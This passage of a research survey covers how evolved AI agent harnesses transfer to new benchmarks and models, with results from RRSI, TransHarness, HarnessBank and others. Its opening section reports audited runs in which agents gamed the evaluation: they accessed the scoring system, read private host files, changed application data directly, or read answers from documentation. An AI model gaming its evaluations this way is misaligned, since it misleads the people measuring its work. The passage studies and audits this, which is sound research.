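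The number of invalid runs fell from 293 with the original harness to 17 with the evolved one. In most of its invalid runs, the original agent had accessed the scoring system or read private files on the computer that hosted the applications. The evolved agent did neither, but in all 17 of its invalid runs it directly changed the data of a single application.

After an audit, Zhang and colleagues counted invalid runs as failures, which lowered the original agent's score much more than the evolved agent's. Without the audit, they would have underestimated the improvement.

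The new instructions may explain the change. The original prompt restricted the agent to the visible interface, which left it with no permitted alternative when it got stuck. The evolved harness allows limited use of the application's own functions and includes an instruction to check that changes have been saved. Zhang and colleagues caution that software blocks on known forms of cheating may also have contributed. They did not test the instructions and the blocks separately, or show that the archive was responsible.

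They found very little cheating on Terminal-Bench either. Among 370 successful runs, they confirmed one case, in which the agent had read the answer in a task's published documentation. *Evo-Bench* (2026) describes a similar audit of both the evolver's and the task agent's records, after which every affected attempt is scored zero and the totals are recalculated.

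## Transfer to other benchmarks and kinds of work

A harness that relies on the rule about column F should lose its advantage on a benchmark that somebody else built. Researchers can check this by running the evolved harness, unchanged, on such a benchmark. Repeating the whole search on the new benchmark only tests whether the search procedure finds something useful there, so a procedure that found a new shortcut on every benchmark would still pass.

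Luo and colleagues ran a separate search for each of HarnessBank's seven benchmarks, so their results don't show that a harness evolved for mathematics would help with office documents.

### From terminal jobs to software repairs

Lin and colleagues evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench 2 and ran it unchanged on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Xia, Han and colleagues did the same with Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *RRSI* (2026), running a separate search for each of two models. Their method, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, edits one current harness under several rules meant to limit overfitting.

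| Search | Model | Gain on Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified, original | SWE-bench Verified, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' method | GPT-5.4 | 7.3 | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| RRSI | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0 | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| RRSI | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.1 | 76.8% | 79.0% |

The gains on SWE-bench Verified are 2, 9 and 11 tasks out of 500. We would expect them to be smaller than the gains on Terminal-Bench even without overfitting, because the Terminal-Bench gains include selection noise.

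Lin and colleagues conclude that their harness contains general engineering experience rather than tuning for one benchmark, but two extra tasks are very weak support for that. The harness did better than the original on the largest project, Django, and worse on three of the smaller ones. However, it did no harm overall and used 12% fewer tokens, whereas two rival methods that also started from the original scored slightly below it.

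Zhang, Dai and colleagues also ran DarwinX's best Terminal-Bench harness on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 84.2% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. They compare this with 80.8% for a different harness equipped for fixing code, rather than with the original Monet agent, so the 17-task difference doesn't measure what evolution added. That second harness was also the weakest of those they compared. In the RRSI experiments, an unevolved general-purpose harness reached 82.0% with the same model.

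The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents started from a much lower level and gained more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the best agent evolved on SWE-bench and ran it on Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%. The original agent scored 14.2%, and the agent evolved on Polyglot itself scored only slightly higher than the transferred one, at 30.7%. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original and 50.0% for the agent evolved there.

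Transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot probably worked better than the reverse because the improvements found on SWE-bench were more general. The original agent could only view and replace whole files. On SWE-bench it evolved tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages, which help with almost any programming task. Most Polyglot tasks involve writing a single file from scratch, so a search there is less likely to produce the tools that SWE-bench requires.

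Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a search that used only Polyglot's Python tasks. On other programming languages, the resulting agent did far better than the original agent and about as well as one evolved on all the languages. Its edits were therefore not specific to Python, although the tasks still came from one benchmark and shared a format.

### From invented requests to real web tasks

DarwinX's largest gain came from web tasks. Language models read the documentation of each web application and invented requests a user might make, without seeing any of the benchmark's tasks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues filtered out vague requests and near-duplicates, then drew 25 requests for each of 12 applications. These 300 requests formed the search set, and a language model judged whether the agent had fulfilled them.

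The test used the 1,260 real tasks in WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of ten simulated web applications. Programs checked the results, so changes to the harness that only improved the judge's ratings would not have raised the score. Monet's score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting every run that failed the cheating audit as a failure.

Nine of the ten applications also appeared in the search, so most of this result shows transfer to new requests in familiar applications. The exception is Gmail, where the original agent solved 15 of 60 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59. This gain is impressive, although the search did include a related application for Gmail accounts and contacts.

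The original agent was a weak starting point because Monet was a coding agent the researchers had adapted to control a browser. Browser Use, a standard harness for web tasks, scored 86.1% with the same model. Switching to it would have gained 42.6 of the 49.5 points without any search. The evolved harness still beat Browser Use by 6.9 points, or about 87 tasks, which is too many to explain by luck on individual attempts.

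### From legal work to other office work

RRSI provides the clearest evidence that a search can limit overfitting to a benchmark, and it does so without a diverse archive. It applies these rules:

- The evolver can combine several edits in one candidate early on but fewer later. In round t of T, the limit is b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)), rounded to a whole number.
- The evolver sees a record of every candidate tested so far. If the search stalls, it must spend part of its edits on parts of the harness that it has not yet changed.
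- A critic rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. It does this before the candidate gets a score.
- A candidate must score at least S* − δ, where S* is the best score so far and δ is the variation that the researchers measured by rerunning the original harness.
- If a candidate gains more than δ over the current harness, its proportional increase in tokens can be at most β₀ + β₁ × gain. The constants β₀ and β₁ set how much extra computation a gain can justify.
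- The evolver receives suggestions to delete parts that have not recently raised the score.

The critic might well reject the rule about column F.

Xia, Han and colleagues compared RRSI with four other searches that used the same model, original harness and number of candidates. All five searches used the same 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The researchers then ran each final harness on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three benchmarks of office work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents. The table shows gains over the original harness in percentage points, with the three office benchmarks averaged.

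| Method | Search tasks | New Harvey LAB tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

The methods differ little on the unseen Harvey LAB tasks, where Meta-Harness and RRSI have the same gain. On the other benchmarks, RRSI gains four times as much as Meta-Harness.

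When the researchers removed all of RRSI's rules, the gain on the search tasks rose to 3.4 points and the gain on the other benchmarks fell to 0.6. The gain on the other benchmarks was 1.3 points with only the rules for proposing edits and 2.2 with only the rules for accepting them. We would expect this pattern if the rules prevented overfitting.

Extra computation may explain part of RRSI's gain, because its final harness used 55% more tokens than the original. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the harness evolved without the rules used 144% more tokens than the original and gained much less. The language models that grade office work might also reward a certain style of writing, so the researchers ran another search on EngDesign, a benchmark of engineering problems that simulators grade. The harness gained 4.9 points there and 4.3 on Frontier-Eng, another engineering benchmark.

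These transfers all stay within one broad kind of work. For example, legal and office tasks both involve reading documents and writing a report, so the results don't show that a legal harness would help with programming.

### When repairs outweigh losses

An evolved harness can repair many failures on a new benchmark and still lower the score, because it also disrupts tasks that the original harness could do. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express the balance with three quantities. Let p be the share of attempts in which the original harness succeeds. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of its failures that the evolved harness turns into successes, and let q be the regression rate, the share of its successes that the evolved harness loses. The new success rate is p − pq + (1 − p)r, so the change is

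(1 − p)r − pq.

This is above zero only if

q < r × (1 − p) / p.

The original agent in the main comparison had a success rate of p = 0.732, so (1 − p)/p = 0.268/0.732 ≈ 0.37. For a new harness to improve the score, its regression rate must therefore be less than about 37% of its recovery rate. If the new harness repaired half of the failures, it would gain 0.268 × 0.5 = 0.134, or 13.4 percentage points. It would lose that entire gain if it also turned 18.3% of the successes into failures, since 0.732 × 0.183 ≈ 0.134.

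A weak agent has much more leeway. The Darwin Gödel Machine started at p = 0.2 on SWE-bench, where (1 − p)/p is 4. At that level, a new harness could break solved tasks at almost four times the rate at which it fixed failed ones and still raise the score. This is one reason why large transfer gains from very simple agents are little evidence of what evolution can add to a good one.

TransHarness tries to reduce the losses by intervening only in particular situations:

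1. A model compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. It writes a policy, consisting of a trigger that detects a situation and guidance about what the agent should check.
2. A reviewer narrows the policy where necessary. In one case, "fix any failures" became an instruction to repair failures caused by the current change and only report unrelated ones.
3. A program replays recorded attempts at other search tasks to see when the trigger would fire. It rejects a policy that fires in both attempts of at least 90% of the pairs, or that singles out successful attempts more often than failed ones.
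4. Another model rejects policies with an unsupported diagnosis or with guidance that depends on the original task's solution.
5. The remaining policies together form the new harness.

The search set contains 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with three attempts at each. The main target is DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks that shares no code projects with the search set. To measure how different the two sets are, the researchers sorted tasks by application, such as business software or programming tools, and calculated

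D = ½ × the sum of |share of search tasks − share of target tasks| over all types.

D is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for mixtures with nothing in common. It was 0.70 between the search set and DeepSWE. When they split DeepSWE into search and test tasks, D between the two sets averaged 0.13.

Four methods received the same 300 recorded attempts, the same model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and the same original harness. One of them, Self-Harness, looks for recurring weaknesses and checks each edit for gains and losses. The table compares 339 attempts on DeepSWE with the original harness's attempts at the same tasks.

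| Method | Failures repaired | Successes lost | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 43 | 57 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 45 | 44 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 39 | 38 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 44 | 33 | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness had gained 2.0 points on the search set. On DeepSWE, it repaired almost as many failures as TransHarness, but its regression rate was 23% (57 of 248 successes), above the limit of about 17% set by its recovery rate. TransHarness's regression rate was 13%, below its limit of about 18%.

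Luck adds about as many repairs as losses, so the net change is more informative than either column alone. For TransHarness, the 95% confidence interval for the net change is −2.4 to 8.8 points. The gains in the three runs were 6.2, 3.5 and 0.0 points.

The comparison also puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Meta-Harness tested only one candidate, and RRSI tested only four, on ten tasks each. None of RRSI's candidates met its acceptance rule, so a normal RRSI search would have kept the original harness, but the researchers tested the best rejected candidate instead. The results therefore don't contradict RRSI's success on office work.

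Better evidence for TransHarness comes from repeating its search for three models, each with two harnesses, and testing on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. All 12 scores rose, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. This would be very unlikely if the method had no effect, even though the 12 tests share some tasks and so are not fully independent.

Xia, Wang and colleagues also varied the number of search tasks:

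| Search tasks | Failures repaired | Successes lost | Score on DeepSWE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original harness) | – | – | 73.2% | – |
| 25 | 41 | 52 | 69.9% | −3.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 58 | 70.8% | −2.4 |
| 75 | 48 | 44 | 74.3% | +1.2 |
| 100 | 44 | 33 | 76.4% | +3.2 |

The harness from 50 tasks fixed the most failures but also caused the most new ones. More search tasks seem to help mainly by showing where a policy hurts performance. The researchers built the first three harnesses with a somewhat different procedure from the last one, so comparing 75 with 100 tasks does not isolate the effect of the number of tasks. The differences between neighbouring rows are also small enough to be due to chance.

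### One harness for several benchmarks

Evolving a single harness on several benchmarks at once can also discourage shortcuts, because a rule about column F is less useful when most of the tasks have no columns. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* describes a search that draws each batch of tasks from five benchmarks, covering terminal jobs, general assistance, office documents, banking support and software repair. The search starts from a 49-line harness and limits how many lines each round can add.

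With GPT-5.6 Sol, the evolved harness raised the average score on five other benchmarks from 58.5% to 70.9%, about the same as Codex, OpenAI's own harness for coding agents. But 11.2 of the 12.5 points gained came from BrowseComp-Plus, which involves searching a large collection of documents and where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

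The gain on BrowseComp-Plus came from shortening long command outputs. The original harness passed the complete output of every command to the model, and a broad search could return tens of millions of characters. This exceeded the model's input limit and ended the attempt on 65 tasks. The evolved harness answered 57 of those 65 correctly. Shortening output is a general improvement, but most harnesses already do it, so we should not expect similar gains when the search starts from a better harness.

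The same project shows that later specialisation can undo earlier gains. Two more rounds, mainly on the Claw-Eval benchmark, raised the harness's score there but lowered its average on the original five benchmarks by 2.7 points. One new rule made a whole category of assistant tasks impossible. The search had included 20 previously solved tasks to catch such damage, but none belonged to that category.

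*Evo-Bench* also aims for one harness that works across benchmarks, but its final test uses new tasks from the same five benchmarks as the search. The evolver works with 160 tasks, and the researchers then run its last harness on 448 others. They call the 160 tasks a validation suite, but these tasks serve as a search set because the evolver reads the agent's attempts at them.

Nine models served as the evolver. On average, their harnesses gained 25 points on web search, 5 on general agent tasks and 1 on office work. The original harness had only a tool for running commands, so adding web tools fixed an obvious gap for web search, but there was no similarly easy fix for office work.

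The best evolver, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a router that recognises the type of task and selects prompts and tools specific to that type, so its single harness is partly a collection of specialised ones. The separation prevents a rule for spreadsheets from interfering with web searches, but the specialised parts may help little with a new kind of work.

Evo-Bench probably overstates the gains on ordinary tasks, because it selects tasks on which a better harness makes a difference. Its makers ran 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks and calculated how strongly each task's scores correlated with the harnesses' average scores on the other tasks. They discarded tasks with no positive correlation and favoured those with the highest. This makes evolvers easier to compare.

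### Archives and transfer

Researchers have moved harnesses from several systems to other benchmarks. Of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and DarwinX keep a varied archive of agents and choose parents from it. Meta-Harness stores earlier candidates but does not sort them for variety. RRSI, Lin and colleagues' method, and the multi-task search each continue from one current harness. TransHarness writes its policies separately and combines those that pass its checks.

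None of these studies isolates an archive's effect on transfer. The comparison of the Darwin Gödel Machine with and without an archive covers only the benchmarks that guided the searches. Zhang, Dai and colleagues did not run DarwinX without an archive. The RRSI paper mentions HarnessBank's archive as an alternative but does not include it in its comparison.

RRSI shows that a search can transfer well while keeping only one current harness. It also encourages some variety, because one of its rules sends the evolver to neglected parts of the harness when the search stalls. But the researchers removed this rule only together with the other rules for proposing edits, so its own contribution is unknown.

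TransHarness provides indirect evidence on whether to sort repairs by cause of failure. Each of its policies addresses a diagnosed mistake, and their success on DeepSWE supports the idea that the same mistakes recur in unrelated projects. But when the researchers kept each policy's trigger and diagnosis and replaced its advice to re-examine the evidence with a fixed correction, the score fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, well below the original harness's score. Sorting by cause of failure would put both versions of a policy in the same group.

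## Transfer to other models

People often replace an agent's model when a better or cheaper one comes out, and they may want to keep the harness. To test whether a harness evolved with one model also helps another, researchers run it with the other model without further edits.

Let U(M, H; D) be the average score of model M with harness H on the tasks in D. Suppose that one search starts from the original harness H₀ and produces H_A for model A, while a separate search produces H_B for model B. Then, for model B,

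transferred gain = U(B, H_A; D) − U(B, H₀; D),

native gain = U(B, H_B; D) − U(B, H₀; D).

If the transferred gain is positive, B's users are better off keeping the old harness than returning to the original. If the native gain is larger, a new search would help them further. Most studies measure only the transferred gain, because measuring the native gain requires another search.

### Fitting a model and fitting tasks

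Suppose the spreadsheet agent's model often forgets to save the file, and the evolver writes code that saves it automatically. This repair works on any spreadsheet, but it does nothing for a model that always saves. The rule about column F has the opposite pattern:

| Edit | Same model, new spreadsheets | New model, same spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
| Save the file automatically | the gain remains | the gain disappears if the new model always saves |
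| Check column F first | the gain disappears | the gain remains |

Only the column F rule is overfitted, because its gain depends on the tasks in the search benchmark. The automatic save is fitted to the model, and someone who keeps the same model loses nothing by using a harness fitted to it.

A harness that works with many models can still be badly overfitted. One of the ALFWorld harnesses that Ding and colleagues examined no longer called its model, so it would get the same score with any model. To rule out overfitting to either the model or the search set, researchers have to change the model and also use tasks that don't share the search set's quirks.

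### HarnessBank's cross-model experiment

Luo and colleagues tested whether repairs are fitted to particular models. Besides Qwen3.6-27B, they ran HarnessBank on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They then tried some of the repairs on models with a different main failure.

On AppWorld, the 27B model often produced empty turns, and its repair makes the agent verify its work before finishing. The other two models made careless errors, and their repair is a checklist to go through before submitting. The table shows test gains in percentage points. The 27B model's gain with its own repair comes from HarnessBank's main experiment.

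| Model | Main failure on AppWorld | Verify before finishing | Checklist before submitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | empty turns | +15.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 397B | careless errors | +0.2 | +13.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | careless errors | +5.8 | +13.5 |

On Omni-MATH, both Qwen models had the same problem, thinking-runaway. The harness evolved for the 27B model raised that model's score by 11.7 points and the 397B model's by 11.0, so nearly all of the gain transferred.

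Gemini reasoned too little on the same benchmark. The recovery code in the transferred harness never ran because there were no runaways, and the score fell by 1.5 points. Gemini's own repair made it reason more, which raised its score by 15.3 points. When Luo and colleagues added this increase in reasoning to the 397B model's evolved harness, that model's score fell by 15.7 points.

### How well the matching law holds

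Luo and colleagues summarise these results as a "matching law", in which a repair helps only the models whose main failure it addresses. The evidence covers three models from two families on two benchmarks.

The gains from matching repairs are weaker evidence for the law than they seem, because HarnessBank searches for edits that help a given model. We would expect its chosen repair to help that model whether or not the diagnosis is right. A better test of the law is to move a repair to a model it was not selected for. The transfers described above include five such cases. The law predicts a gain in one of them, the 397B model on Omni-MATH, and the gain there was large. It predicts no gain in the other four. Three of those results were close to zero, and the fourth was Gemini's 5.8 points on AppWorld.

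Luo and colleagues explain the exception by noting that both AppWorld repairs include a verification step, so the mismatched repair is partly right for Gemini. But the 397B model also made careless errors and gained only 0.2 points from the same repair. For the explanation to hold, the two models would have to differ in some other way.

The exception may also be noise. Gemini's gain of 13.5 points from the checklist has z = 4.15, which implies a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the other comparison has a similar standard error, its 5.8-point difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just below HarnessBank's threshold.

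The same repair worked for both Qwen models on Omni-MATH, but they needed different repairs on AppWorld, so model family alone can't explain which repairs transfer. Only one case supports the prediction that a repair can transfer between models that share a failure. A language model also assigned the failure labels, and it is easier to find a match after seeing which repairs work. A stronger test would label the failures of several new models and predict which existing repairs will help each one before trying any of the repairs.

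### Swaps among other models

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, report a similar experiment with the method of Lin and colleagues. They ran a separate search for each of three models on a mixture of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They then tried every harness with every model on 55 held-out tasks. The gains are in percentage points over the same model's original harness:

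| Harness evolved with | Run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Run with GLM-5.1 | Run with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +9.1 | +7.3 | −3.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +7.3 | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.8 | −7.3 | +5.5 |

The average gain was 6.1 points when a model used its own harness and 0.3 points when it used another model's. Zheng and colleagues explain this in much the same way as Luo and colleagues. GLM often reasoned or researched without writing the required file, so its harness pushes the agent to act. GPT-5.4 tended to submit files that broke a task rule, so its harness inspects the files.

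These results are uncertain, because each combination of model and harness attempted the 55 tasks only once, and 7.3 points is a difference of four tasks. GLM gained more from DeepSeek's harness than from its own, perhaps because its own search had gone badly. The validation score in GLM's search was highest after the first of five passes through the search tasks and then fell sharply, so the selected harness contained only the early edits.

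In a larger set of transfers, the average gain was also close to zero. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten harnesses that various methods had evolved with a small model on SWE-rebench, a collection of recent software repairs. Each was run with Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 108 test tasks, three times each. With DeepSeek, eight of the ten scored below the original harness, and the average change was −1.6 points. However, most of the harnesses had gained only about one to four points with the small model, so there was little improvement to transfer.

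One evolved harness raised Qwen's score from 13.9% to 21.0%. With the original harness, Qwen edited files only through shell commands, and quoting errors often ruined the edits. The evolved harness has an editing tool that avoids the shell. Qwen used this tool in all 108 tasks, and in each of the eight tasks that went from failure to success, a quoting error had spoiled the original attempt. The same harness raised DeepSeek's score by only 0.9 points.

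Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that repairs carry over to other models when they fix common tool errors, but not when they fix one model's habits. This result fits the matching law and makes it more useful by suggesting which failures models are likely to share.

### Harnesses that helped every model

Other studies found broader transfer. Zhang and colleagues ran the HarnessCompass harness, evolved with GPT-5.4, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.0% to 73.8%. On the 450 tasks that the search had not used, Sonnet gained 3.4 points and GPT-5.4 gained 8.8.

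We can't tell how much of this difference comes from fitting the harness to GPT-5.4. Sonnet started much higher, so it had fewer failures to repair, and Zhang and colleagues did not evolve a harness for Sonnet. HarnessCompass also starts with only a shell tool, so some of its additions may be useful to almost any model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that an agent the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet still beat the original agent when they switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3-mini. The evolved agent's better editing tools are useful to any model that writes code.

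Lin and colleagues moved their harness from GPT-5.4 to several other models, and all of them improved. Models from other families gained more than GPT-5.4's close relatives, the opposite of what we would expect from a harness fitted to GPT-5.4. But the tests used the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that had guided the search, and a harness containing facts about those tasks would also have helped every model.

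Several smaller tests also found gains with every model:

- In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness found with GPT-5.3-Codex improved six other models on Terminal-Bench, by between 3.8 points (GPT-4.1) and 23.3 points (GLM-5). The benchmark's held-out split in that study has only 18 tasks.
- In *SelfSearch* (2026), two agents evolved with GPT-5.6 Sol improved the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash on SWE-bench Verified by 1.6 and 3.3 points. Two evolved with DeepSeek V4 Pro improved GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 4.2 and 1.7 points.
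- In *HarnessNet* (2026), a system of cooperating agents evolved with Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld was also successful with two other small models. One solved 69% of the test games and the other 50%, whereas both failed most games without a harness.

The ALFWorld result is the hardest to interpret, because harnesses for that benchmark can do much of the task without the model. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) separates fit to the model from fit to the task more clearly, by changing each in turn. Prompts evolved with Qwen3-8B usually still helped when another model used them on the same task, but they were specialised for that type of task.

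These results are compatible with a weak version of the matching law, in which models share many failures but differ in others, with more shared failures when the original harness lacks basic tools. They don't support the stronger claim that every model needs its own harness.

### Models that cannot use the repair

Even when the diagnosis fits a new model, the repair may not help, because the model also has to act on it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which models gain most from evolved harnesses. Each harness evolved while its own model worked through a series of tasks, rather than being frozen and transferred to another model. Each task counted towards the score before the evolver saw the result.

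The table shows each model's gain in percentage points, with its original success rate in brackets. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools, and SkillsBench tests jobs for which written procedures are available.

| Task model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6%) | +1.0 (from 3.6%) | +5.8 (from 0.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7%) | +4.3 (from 25.0%) | +1.1 (from 4.7%) |
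| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2%) | +7.0 (from 28.0%) | +7.0 (from 0.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0%) | +3.6 (from 42.4%) | +15.1 (from 5.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2%) | +3.2 (from 54.0%) | +3.5 (from 24.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2%) | +3.6 (from 61.0%) | +5.8 (from 25.6%) |

Mid-strength models gained the most on SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas. The pattern was less clear on SkillsBench, where Haiku gained a lot and Qwen3-235B gained almost nothing. All the gains are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from three different evolvers.

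Lin, Wu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain less because they have fewer failures left to fix. This can account for the difference in gains on MCP-Atlas, where Opus's gain equals 9% of its original failures and GPT-OSS-120B's equals 10%. It explains only part of the difference on SWE-bench Verified, where the figures are 10% for Opus and 24% for Qwen3-235B.

The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, had the most to gain, but it often failed to use its harness. On SkillsBench, it opened a written procedure in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. When Qwen3-32B did open one, it followed the guidance 14% of the time, according to a model acting as judge, compared with 76% for Opus. It also followed the guidance less closely as an attempt went on.

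A harness that consists mostly of advice could therefore fail to transfer to a weaker model even if the advice is correct. Control code should be less vulnerable, because it runs whether or not the model follows instructions. For example, HarnessBank's recovery from thinking-runaway does not require the model to detect the problem.

The choice of evolver mattered much less than the choice of task model. Average gains across seven evolvers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the small Qwen3.5-9B produced gains similar to those of Opus. HarnessBank's stronger evolver may therefore explain less of its lead over GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine than one might suspect. But the evolvers in this study wrote only skills, prompts and memories, and control code may be harder to write well.

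### Using an old archive with a new model

If different models need different repairs, a diverse archive could be useful when the model changes. A search that keeps a single harness has only the combination of repairs that worked best for the old model. An archive also keeps repairs for less common failures, and one of those failures may be the new model's main problem. Users could run the stored elites with the new model and continue from the best one, which might take much less compute than a new search. The archive could help in this way even if it had not reduced overfitting.

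However, HarnessBank limits the idea because it adds a harness to its archive only after a significant gain with the current model. The checklist that helped the 397B model and Gemini on AppWorld gained only 1.2 points with the 27B model, so an archive built for the 27B model would probably have excluded it. That archive would probably also have excluded the increase in reasoning used for Gemini on Omni-MATH, because the 27B model already reasoned too much. The archive can hold repairs for the old model's minor failures, but not for failures the old model never had.

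An archive intended for use with later models would need looser rules about what to store. It could keep harmless repairs for failures that the current model rarely has, but it would also fill up with edits that never help any model. Either way, the stored harnesses would need to be retested on each new model, because their scores were measured with the old one.

Wang, Ge and colleagues came closest to testing this idea when they continued the search for two rounds after changing the model. Some runs started from the old evolved harness and others from the original one. With both new models, the best run from an old evolved harness beat the best run from the original, by 22.8% to 17.9% with Qwen and 33.0% to 24.4% with DeepSeek. But this comparison favours the old evolved harnesses, because their result is the best of ten configurations and the other is the best of two.

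Two of the search methods ran both ways, which allows a fairer comparison:

| New model | Search method | From the old harness | From the original harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | self-evolving optimizer | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | VERSE | 18.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | self-evolving optimizer | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | VERSE | 27.2% | 23.2% |

Starting from the old harness gave a higher score in three of the four pairs, and the average gain over all four was 2.4 points. This is weak evidence for reuse because each result comes from a single search. With DeepSeek, all four harnesses also scored below the 28.1% that the original harness reached without any search.

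These runs reused one old harness rather than a collection of alternatives, so they don't show whether diversity helps. When Luo and colleagues moved HarnessBank to other models, they started each search afresh instead of from the 27B model's archive, and they concluded that what carries over is the process of diagnosis, search and verification. *Self-Harness* (2026) also supports repeating the search, since its procedure improved three models on all three benchmarks. However, the procedure used its "held-out" scores to decide which edits to accept, so they are validation scores.

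Researchers could directly test the value of a diverse archive by running three searches with a new model, each on the same budget. One would start from all the old elites, one from only the best of them, and one from the original harness. If diversity helps, the first search should produce the harness that does best on a sealed test, and this should hold for several new models.
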